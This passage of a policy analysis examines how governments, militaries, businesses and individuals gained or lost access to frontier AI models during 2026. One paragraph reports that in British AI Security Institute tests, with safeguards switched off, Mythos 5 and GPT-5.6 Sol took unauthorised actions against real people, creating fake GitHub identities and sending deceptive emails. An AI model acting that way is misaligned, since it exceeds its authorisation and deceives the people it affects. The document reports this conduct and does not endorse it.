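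The White House answers that the program is voluntary. The order's text says so, but the program is voluntary in practice only if a developer can decline and launch on its own schedule without being punished. The government has not said which companies take part, so the public can't know whether any has tried this. Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the program's reviews and partner lists, and OpenAI's experience later that month fits that warning.

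### How strong is the security case?

Defenders of the policy point to a real danger. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on a test of exploiting such flaws. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore put it below its "Critical" level. The government had good reason to look closely at Sol before release. Its reason for also holding back Luna, the cheapest version, is less obvious, although OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber ability for all three versions.

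More evidence of danger came in July. During security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so an ordinary customer was unlikely to see the same behaviour. Choosing trustworthy customers would not have prevented these actions, because the models took them without authorisation.

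The June 12 directive is harder to defend on security grounds. The only published evidence for it is a technique that, according to Anthropic, weaker models could match. Officials may have had classified information about a greater danger, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But the ban covered all foreigners, including British hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, which is much broader than a concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence would require.

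Restrictions on American models also achieve less when similar models are available elsewhere. Around the time Gold Eagle launched, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. The result suggests that a delay gives defenders weeks or months rather than years, though one benchmark doesn't prove equal hacking ability.

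There are also security reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing the benchmarks would show adversaries which abilities worry the US most, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to the rules on confidentiality, the length of reviews or the way partners qualify.

The order does not classify the framework. A White House official defended the decision not to publish it but did not claim that publication would cause harm, telling Axios only that the government would not "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The government could publish the framework while keeping the threshold secret.

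### Large companies, loyal companies and allies

The complaint that the process favours large companies is partly right. Three of the biggest developers saw a draft of the framework, and a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the final version. Companies that know the rules can plan their launches around them, while smaller developers have to guess. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, but it may not have shown them the rules.

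Large developers have also borne most of the losses and delays so far. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of Fable sales, and OpenAI had to postpone a full launch. Smaller companies that make open models avoid the review, although some told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer government-approved models.

The advantage of size is clearer among customers. The order mentions rural hospitals and community banks, yet the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 included many of the largest companies in America. Their size may be a good reason to protect them first, as with Glasswing, but it doesn't justify the government keeping the criteria secret.

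There is less evidence that the administration rewards loyalty. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the June 12 directive was retaliation. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since early 2026 over limits on the military use of Claude and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

OpenAI was on better terms with the government and still had to restrict its model two weeks later, which counts against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. However, OpenAI had a month of discussions and a negotiated preview, whereas Anthropic lost a product already on sale, on a Friday evening and without a written explanation. A grudge could explain that difference, but so could timing, since Fable was already public when the government received the Amazon report.

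The Center for American Progress also describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Nothing on the public record suggests that this has happened. The worry is still reasonable, because without a published list or criteria, or a right of appeal, outsiders would have no good way to detect such favouritism.

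The complaint about allies has the strongest evidence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days because of the directive. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, only American organisations got it. The G7 countries discussed their own trusted-partner scheme that month, but Chatham House expected that limiting a scheme to certain countries would increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without.

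Allies have so far been excluded only temporarily, but it happened again in September, to Britain's AI Security Institute, when the framework was already in place. A British or European agency that plans its defences around an American model therefore has to allow for losing the model at short notice and perhaps never learning why.

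## Defense and intelligence customers

The US government also uses frontier models for its own work. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies pay for operational access, as banks and hospitals do, but they have secret data and legal powers that no private customer has. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over who decides how the military may use a model.

### What sets these customers apart

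Ordinary businesses use a model over the internet, and the developer can usually store their conversations and scan them for misuse. Military and intelligence agencies do much of their most sensitive work on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances. A model on such a network runs on computers inside it, and the prompts and answers stay there, so the developer can't monitor this use in the normal way unless the agency gives some of the company's cleared employees access.

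Defense and intelligence customers may also get a different model from the public. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that work in classified environments. Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles secret documents, because a model that won't discuss them is of little use to an intelligence analyst. Anthropic also said the models were better at understanding intelligence documents and at languages important to national security.

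The data matter at least as much as the model. An agency can give a model intercepted messages, satellite images and reports from informants. Without that data, the same model can only guess when a subscriber asks where a missile launcher is.

Agencies also have legal powers to act on a model's answer. Depending on the agency and the law, a government that picks a person out of a large dataset can tap their phone, arrest them or order a military strike, whereas a company can send them an advertisement or call the police. Government mistakes can therefore be much more serious, and secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to find.

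### Contracts and classified networks

The Pentagon started using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the data company Palantir announced that they would provide Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

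Agencies sometimes get a model through another company rather than directly from its developer. Palantir, for example, builds Claude into software it supplies to the military.

In late February 2026, hours after the Pentagon cut off Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes, but that the company keeps control of its safety systems, runs the models only in the cloud and involves employees with security clearances. Within days, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. According to Axios, critics objected that the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

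RUSI reported that Google and other developers were seeking their own national security deals by June. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using products from Anthropic, whose model the military had used since 2024. By late 2026 OpenAI had an agreement for classified networks.

### Earlier access or a different form?

Most of the known cases involve a different form of access, not an earlier one.

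| Date | What government users had | Compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5 models through Palantir and Amazon | Later, since both were already on sale |
| June 2025 | Claude Gov | A different form, with no head start disclosed |
| February 2026 | A deal for OpenAI models on classified networks | Different terms and setting, with no known head start |
| June 26, 2026 | Mythos 5, restored to approved organisations, including federal agencies | Fewer safeguards, and five days before Fable 5 returned |
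| September 2026 onwards | No Claude at the Pentagon | Behind any paying subscriber |

The June case is the clearest example of government customers getting a capability first, but their head start lasted less than a week, and hospitals or power companies could have been on the same list. The September case shows that government customers can also fall behind. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, anyone in a supported country could buy it, while the Pentagon was excluding Claude from its systems.

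Intelligence agencies see some models before release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. This goes beyond the voluntary 30-day preview described in the executive order, but as far as outsiders can tell, the access is still for evaluation.

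### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude. Its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic prohibited them because it believed that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

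In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the government's actions and calls the record supporting them "slim". Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

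The Pentagon's reasoning came largely from a memo by Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's weights and guardrails. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

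### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and struck it down on August 27. She called it illegal and baseless and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

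The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave only that court the power to review exclusions under a 2018 supply chain law. In April the court declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

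The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. The 2018 law covers the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. Under his reading, the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude are enough to meet the definition, however good the company's intentions. The court said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

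The courts disagree more about free speech. Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

| Government action | State after the latest rulings |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law | In force |
| Separate designation under a narrower procurement law | Struck down |
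| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was still in place when he wrote on November 20.

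### Who sets the limits on use

A developer can limit military use through a contract or through training. Anthropic's contract turned out to be weak protection, because its two prohibitions lasted only until the Pentagon stopped accepting them. OpenAI was ready to step in the same day. It says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but it accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected.

Training is a stronger limit because it works even where the developer can't see what users are doing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports from the opinion that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. The Pentagon worried most about such refusals because they can interrupt an operation under way, whereas a contract gives a commander a legal problem to sort out later.

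Anthropic told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", which addresses the fear that it would turn off a model already in use. But the majority pointed out that the military will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The military would therefore still depend on Anthropic's future decisions.

An "any lawful use" contract lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Day to day, the government's own lawyers decide what that includes, often in secret. A court may later overrule them, but only if someone finds out about the use and has the right to sue. This obstacle matters more for surveillance than for most military tasks, because the people affected may never learn they were watched.

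A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals court similarly said that the president and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks.

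However, that argument justifies buying from another company, and the Pentagon did much more. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced restrictions in its contract.

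Henderson's worry seems well founded. A supplier that can only lose a contract can refuse if it is willing to give up the money, but refusing is much harder if it may also lose customers who work with the military. RUSI argues that developers are exposed because each negotiates with the government alone, and that a shared industry standard would help them resist pressure. OpenAI's quick deal shows how hard it would be to maintain such a standard.

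### Claude, Maven and the war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, one day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps officers identify and choose targets. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and it reportedly ran Claude at the time.

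Under the ban, the military could keep using Claude, which it had formally declared a security risk, for up to six months. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, a limit that fell in early September. The department announced that month that it had stopped using them, including in Maven. The delay suggests that officials did not expect Claude to fail at any moment, but it doesn't prove that the risk was invented, since replacing software in the middle of a war is dangerous too.

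One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

Nobody has publicly established what Claude contributed to that strike, if anything. A language model inside a targeting system could summarise reports, translate messages, answer an officer's questions or help rank targets, and its share of the responsibility would vary greatly with the task. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

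A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half. Planners may have prepared and checked many of them before the war, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Still, at that rate, human approval alone is not very reassuring, because someone who approves a target from a summary can check only what the summary includes.

Amodei's answer is the best public evidence of how little a developer can see of how its models are used in classified work. Anthropic knew which models it had supplied, how it had trained them and what the contract prohibited, but it evidently could not look up what officers had asked Claude about Minab. To find out, it would have to ask Palantir or the Pentagon, and neither has to give a full answer about a classified operation.

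The Pentagon used an Anthropic executive's questions about an earlier operation as evidence that the company was unreliable. A developer that wants to keep its military customers therefore has a reason not to check whether they are following its terms.

### When the restricted good is a discovery

Toward the end of 2026, the government became concerned about cryptographic weaknesses that models had found, as well as the models themselves. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on.

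Because these weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, they have always existed, and patching one program won't remove them. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The remedy is to move to those methods, which takes a large organisation years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

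AI companies had been talking with the administration since the summer, VandeHei reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

Accounts differ on whether the companies paused the work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say all three did. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had come to a near standstill in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three complied. In their joint statement, the companies announce no pause and defend the research on the grounds that finding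 weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The companies may have stopped searching for new attacks while continuing to test what their models can do, which would fit most of these accounts.

The public learned about the danger in a confusing week. On November 30 Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era, but independent cryptographers said it was impractical. The companies later said those results were unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported to the government. On December 2 the NSA, supported by eight large technology companies, urged organisations to move to newer encryption faster. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA also joined a separate statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

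A discovery is harder to restrict than a model. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access to Mythos, but no one can take back a mathematical idea that someone has understood. The idea may fit in a few pages and need no special chips to copy. Other researchers can also find it independently, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did, and they know where to look once they hear that a weakness exists. The companies have therefore withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

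The restrictions also apply to developer staff, who normally have the widest access. The companies have limited who can see the findings and are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones. Some staff who built the models may now be less free to use them in this field than they were in the summer.

The NSA is considering further measures, according to Geo News, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for the agency at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

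Seeing the findings first would be valuable to the NSA, which could either warn the public about a weakness or exploit it to read foreign messages until the targets changed their encryption. There is no public evidence that it has exploited the findings, and its December 2 warning came sooner than even the companies expected, which counts in its favour. But when an announcement omits the method, the NSA still knows more than almost everyone who must respond to it.

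In December, Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in research on breaking codes. He had objected in June to officials choosing OpenAI's customers, but the two positions are compatible, since a method for breaking widely used encryption is more dangerous than a general-purpose model and has fewer legitimate uses.

Critics doubt that secrecy will last. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because no one can keep a monopoly on mathematics. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the United States could lose most of its lead in finding the weaknesses during a long pause. But intelligence officials fear that China could steal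 the work, so continuing it could also help China.

Both concerns are reasons for a short period of secrecy while vulnerable encryption is replaced, rather than permanent control. A clearance requirement would fit poorly with that approach. It could keep foreign cryptographers at American companies from working on the problem, and one of Reuters' sources said some might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

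## Enterprises and consumers

Most people and companies can use a frontier model only once it is generally available, which means anyone in a supported country can use it if they accept the terms and pay. Fable 5.2 became generally available on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for that company alone. Two users of the same product, such as Claude or ChatGPT, may still use different models and do very different amounts of work with them.

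### Free accounts, subscriptions and contracts

The table shows how Anthropic divided access to Claude in late 2026. Opus is the model below Fable, and Sonnet is cheaper and weaker than Opus. The subscriptions, from least to most expensive, are Pro, Max and Ultra.

| | Free account | Subscription | Pay-per-use API | Enterprise contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | Sonnet | Fable, at extra cost on Pro | Fable | Fable, if an administrator enables it |
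| Amount of use | Tight limits | Weekly limits, ten times higher on Ultra than on Pro | Customer pays by the token | Customer usually pays by the token |
| Speed | Standard | Priority at busy times on Max and Ultra | Fast mode at twice the price | Priority at busy times |
| Agents | No coding agent or scheduled tasks | Both | Developers build their own | Coding agent, plus tools for whole teams |
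| Data connections | Web search and links to some apps | Also Microsoft 365 and the Chrome browser | Developers build their own | Also search across company data |

The largest gap is between free and paid accounts, because free users get neither Fable nor Opus. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and then have to pay extra or switch to another model.

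OpenAI's plans follow a similar pattern. By August, free users could send ChatGPT unlimited text messages, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Pricing* page from June listed a fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, for free users and reserved advanced reasoning for the paid Plus plan and above. Free users can also run only three scheduled tasks at a time, each at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Plus and Pro subscribers can set up tasks that start automatically, for example when an email arrives.

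Customers also have some control over how long a model reasons before it answers. Developers who used GPT-6 Astra through the API could choose among five levels of effort, from low to max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The price per token is the same at every level, but higher effort can use more tokens, so longer reasoning usually costs more.

Customers can also pay for faster responses. In September OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan that included a mode called Ultrafast, which its $100 and $200 plans lacked. It expanded access to the mode in November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). Ultrafast cost six times the standard token price on OpenAI's enterprise rate card at the end of October.

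An enterprise contract mostly gives the customer more control. Administrators can decide which employees may use which models, keep audit logs and set data retention periods. Anthropic does not train on these customers' data by default, while individual users, including paying ones, have to opt out. Companies that buy through its sales team can also get trials, consultation and, above a certain level of spending, dedicated support.

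This control can leave a company's employees with an older model than ordinary subscribers have, though a bank, for example, may have good reasons to wait. Anthropic initially leaves Fable 5.2 off for enterprise customers, and an administrator can enable it. After seven days, Anthropic switches it on for staff who already have an earlier Fable, unless an administrator has opted out. GPT-6 Astra was also off by default at its launch in September, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warned that it would not switch on automatically after two weeks.

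Subscribers are less certain of what they will get from month to month. On July 20, Anthropic began charging Pro subscribers API prices for Fable 5 and gave them a one-time credit of $100 (The Decoder, *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*). On September 10, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions because of demand for Astra. When sales resumed on September 30, the plan came with about half its previous allowance (Keverenge 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). A month later, after complaints, OpenAI doubled the limits on all its Pro plans (McNeal 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

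### When a weaker model answers

Customers who select Fable 5.2 sometimes get a reply from an older Opus model, because Fable 5.2's classifiers divert some requests. They still have access to Fable 5.2, but they don't get the capability they bought it for on diverted requests.

Developers using Anthropic's API have to plan for flagged requests themselves. The API can decline a flagged request, and Anthropic sends it to another model only if the developer has set up a fallback. Without a fallback, a flagged request could halt an automated job. A fallback lets the job continue, but later steps may build on a weaker model's work.

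Fallbacks also make models harder to compare. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. OpenAI was promoting a rival model at the time, but the exclusion matters to buyers because on tasks like those nine they would have received some of the weaker fallback model's work.

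The classifiers have become less intrusive since the first version of Fable. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic said in September that its new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The starting levels are unstated, so these figures don't show how often a biologist still gets the weaker model.

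OpenAI, by contrast, has become more restrictive on cybersecurity. Before Astra's release, it warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. GPT-6.2 then brought stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI said may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

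### What $20, $200 and $1 million a month buy

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs $2 for input and $10 for output (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Suppose a task, such as fixing a bug in a medium-sized program, requires the model to read 250,000 tokens and write 50,000, including its reasoning. On Fable or Astra, reading costs $2 and writing costs $2, for a total of $4. The same task costs $1 on Sol.

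| Monthly budget | Tasks on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Tokens written | Tasks on GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 250,000 | 20 |
| $200 | 50 | 2.5 million | 200 |
| $1 million | 250,000 | 12.5 billion | 1 million |

The calculation assumes standard speed, no tax or discounts, and the same number of tokens on every model. But models differ in how much they write, a hard task could easily use ten times as many tokens, and failed attempts also cost money.

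Buyers can reduce this cost through caching, because agents often reread the same material and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for cached text. If four-fifths of the input came from the cache, a task on Fable would cost about $2.44, ignoring the charge for storing the text, and $20 would pay for eight tasks instead of five. Customers who can wait may save more, since Anthropic has sold Fable 5 at half price for work submitted in batches, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5*.

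A subscription may be a better deal for individuals than the API, but it is hard to say by how much. Claude Pro cost $20 a month in 2025, according to Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic's Claude*. That buys a month of limited use of Opus, while $20 on the API buys about five tasks on Fable. Max costs $100 and Ultra $200, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic gives the limits for Max and Ultra as multiples of Pro's, which do not convert into a number of tasks.

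Ultra also includes $200 a month in API credits. If a subscriber can spend them on Fable, the credits alone cover the 50 tasks in the table, without using the subscription's own allowance.

A budget of $1 million pays for 250,000 tasks. If each task takes an hour, completing them in a month would keep about 350 agents running day and night. A buyer with this budget can give every problem to several agents, have other agents check the results, and discard most of what they produce, while someone spending $20 can try only five problems, once each.

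### Limits by country and identity

Even generally available models are offered only in the countries their developer supports. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude China, among others. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by organisations from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. A Singapore firm majority-owned by a Chinese company therefore cannot buy Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country.

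Supported countries don't always get a product at the same time. The Claude chatbot opened to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but did not reach the European Union until May 2024. Recent Claude and GPT models have reached most supported countries at the same time, although the US government's directive of June 2026 showed that foreign customers can lose access quickly. Some features still vary by region, and Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more when a customer needs its data processed in a particular place.

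Identity checks for ordinary customers are much lighter than those for security programs. Anthropic removes the five-hour usage limit for Ultra subscribers only after verifying their accounts. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that the verification is automatic and draws on account and payment history. Confirming a phone number is not enough, and Anthropic doesn't publish how long the process takes. The check is meant to prevent fraud and abuse, but a new customer who has paid $200 can still have a tighter limit than an established customer who has paid the same.

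Hayes, Jolson and colleagues argue in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a government review before release delays every ordinary business at once, so it does not by itself change who is ahead. They see a competitive problem when a rival gets early access as a trusted partner, or when a business urgently needs something in the delayed model. For example, a fix for a flaw in the current model might arrive a month late.

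Commercial launches can have a similar first stage. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations in September and promised it to paying subscribers and API customers within days. A head start of a few days is unlikely to matter much to most competitors.

### Is money a tier of its own?

A person who pays anything gets Opus instead of Sonnet, and one who pays enough for Max or the API gets Fable. Above that level, a customer who spends 5,000 times as much mostly gets more usage of the same model.

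Running the same agent more times can produce a better result. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and each attempt costs $4. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (0.99)ⁿ, so spending $20 gives a 5% chance of success, $200 gives 39%, and about $2,000 gives 99%. A company with $1 million therefore has little advantage over one with $2,000 on that problem.

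The advantage is much larger on harder problems. If only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, spending $200 gives about a 0.05% chance of solving the problem, while spending $1 million gives a 92% chance. The wealthy buyer then has nearly exclusive access to the solution, even though everyone can use the same model.

This arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent and someone can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. Attempts by the same model are not really independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Recognising the right answer takes little effort for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but a great deal for a business plan or a medical theory.

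Mythos Preview's 1,000-run search of OpenBSD suggests that extra spending does help find software flaws. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents (agents directed by a lead agent) on one engineering job, so a large budget can be spent on a single problem. But Anthropic has not published a comparison showing how much better a thousand agents do than ten, so it is hard to say where extra spending stops helping.

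On more ordinary work, spending more seems to help little. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A newer model can also help more than a bigger budget. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam than GPT-6 Astra, for less than a third of the cost. Both comparisons come from OpenAI, which was selling the models, and they compare different models rather than larger and smaller budgets for the same one. They still suggest that a company that waited from September to November could have done better on such work than one that spent three times as much in September.

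Companies cannot buy access to a restricted model without the developer's approval. Anthropic charges the same token prices for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so the barrier is approval. OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Rosalind Research, its restricted biology model, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, but sells it only to approved enterprise organisations. A company that could spend $1 million a month but lacked approval would have to do its security research with a model that refuses much of the work or routes it to a weaker one.

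An enterprise contract can, however, give a customer limited access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, the code-scanning tool that now runs on it. Anthropic includes the tool in its enterprise plans but not in its individual or Team plans, so a freelance programmer on Ultra cannot use it, even to protect their own code.

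## Users of open-weight models

A freelance programmer who cannot use Claude Security could have an open-weight model check their code instead. Nobody has to approve the download, and the model's developer never sees the code. But the strongest open-weight models are far too large for a freelancer's computer, so the programmer would probably have to pay a company to run one.

### What a download adds

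When people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot read their prompts or take the model away. On June 17, 2026, during Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5, the Chinese company Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, according to ifeng's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026). A government could ban companies from using GLM-5.2, but neither the government nor Zhipu could switch off copies people had already downloaded.

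Users can also modify the model and study its internals. A bank can fine-tune it on its own records, and a researcher can examine how the weights produce an answer, which few outside evaluators can do with a closed model.

Users of open-weight models can also remove safeguards. A downloaded model has no filters unless the user installs some, so its main safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. The French developer Mistral reports that its Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it tested. Further training can undo such refusals, as it did when OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 for approved security teams. Anyone with an open model's weights can attempt the same, though few have OpenAI's skill or data.

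Moonshot AI tried to limit misuse at an earlier stage. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material lowered the score by only about a tenth, probably because much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

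Licences set some limits on how people use open-weight models. Kimi K3's licence allows most commercial use but imposes extra terms on companies above a certain size that sell access to the model, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026). Such terms matter much less to an anonymous hacker than to an established company.

People who rent an open model from a cloud provider give up part of this control, because the provider handles their prompts and can close their account. But unlike a customer who loses access to Claude, they can move their work to another provider that runs the same weights.

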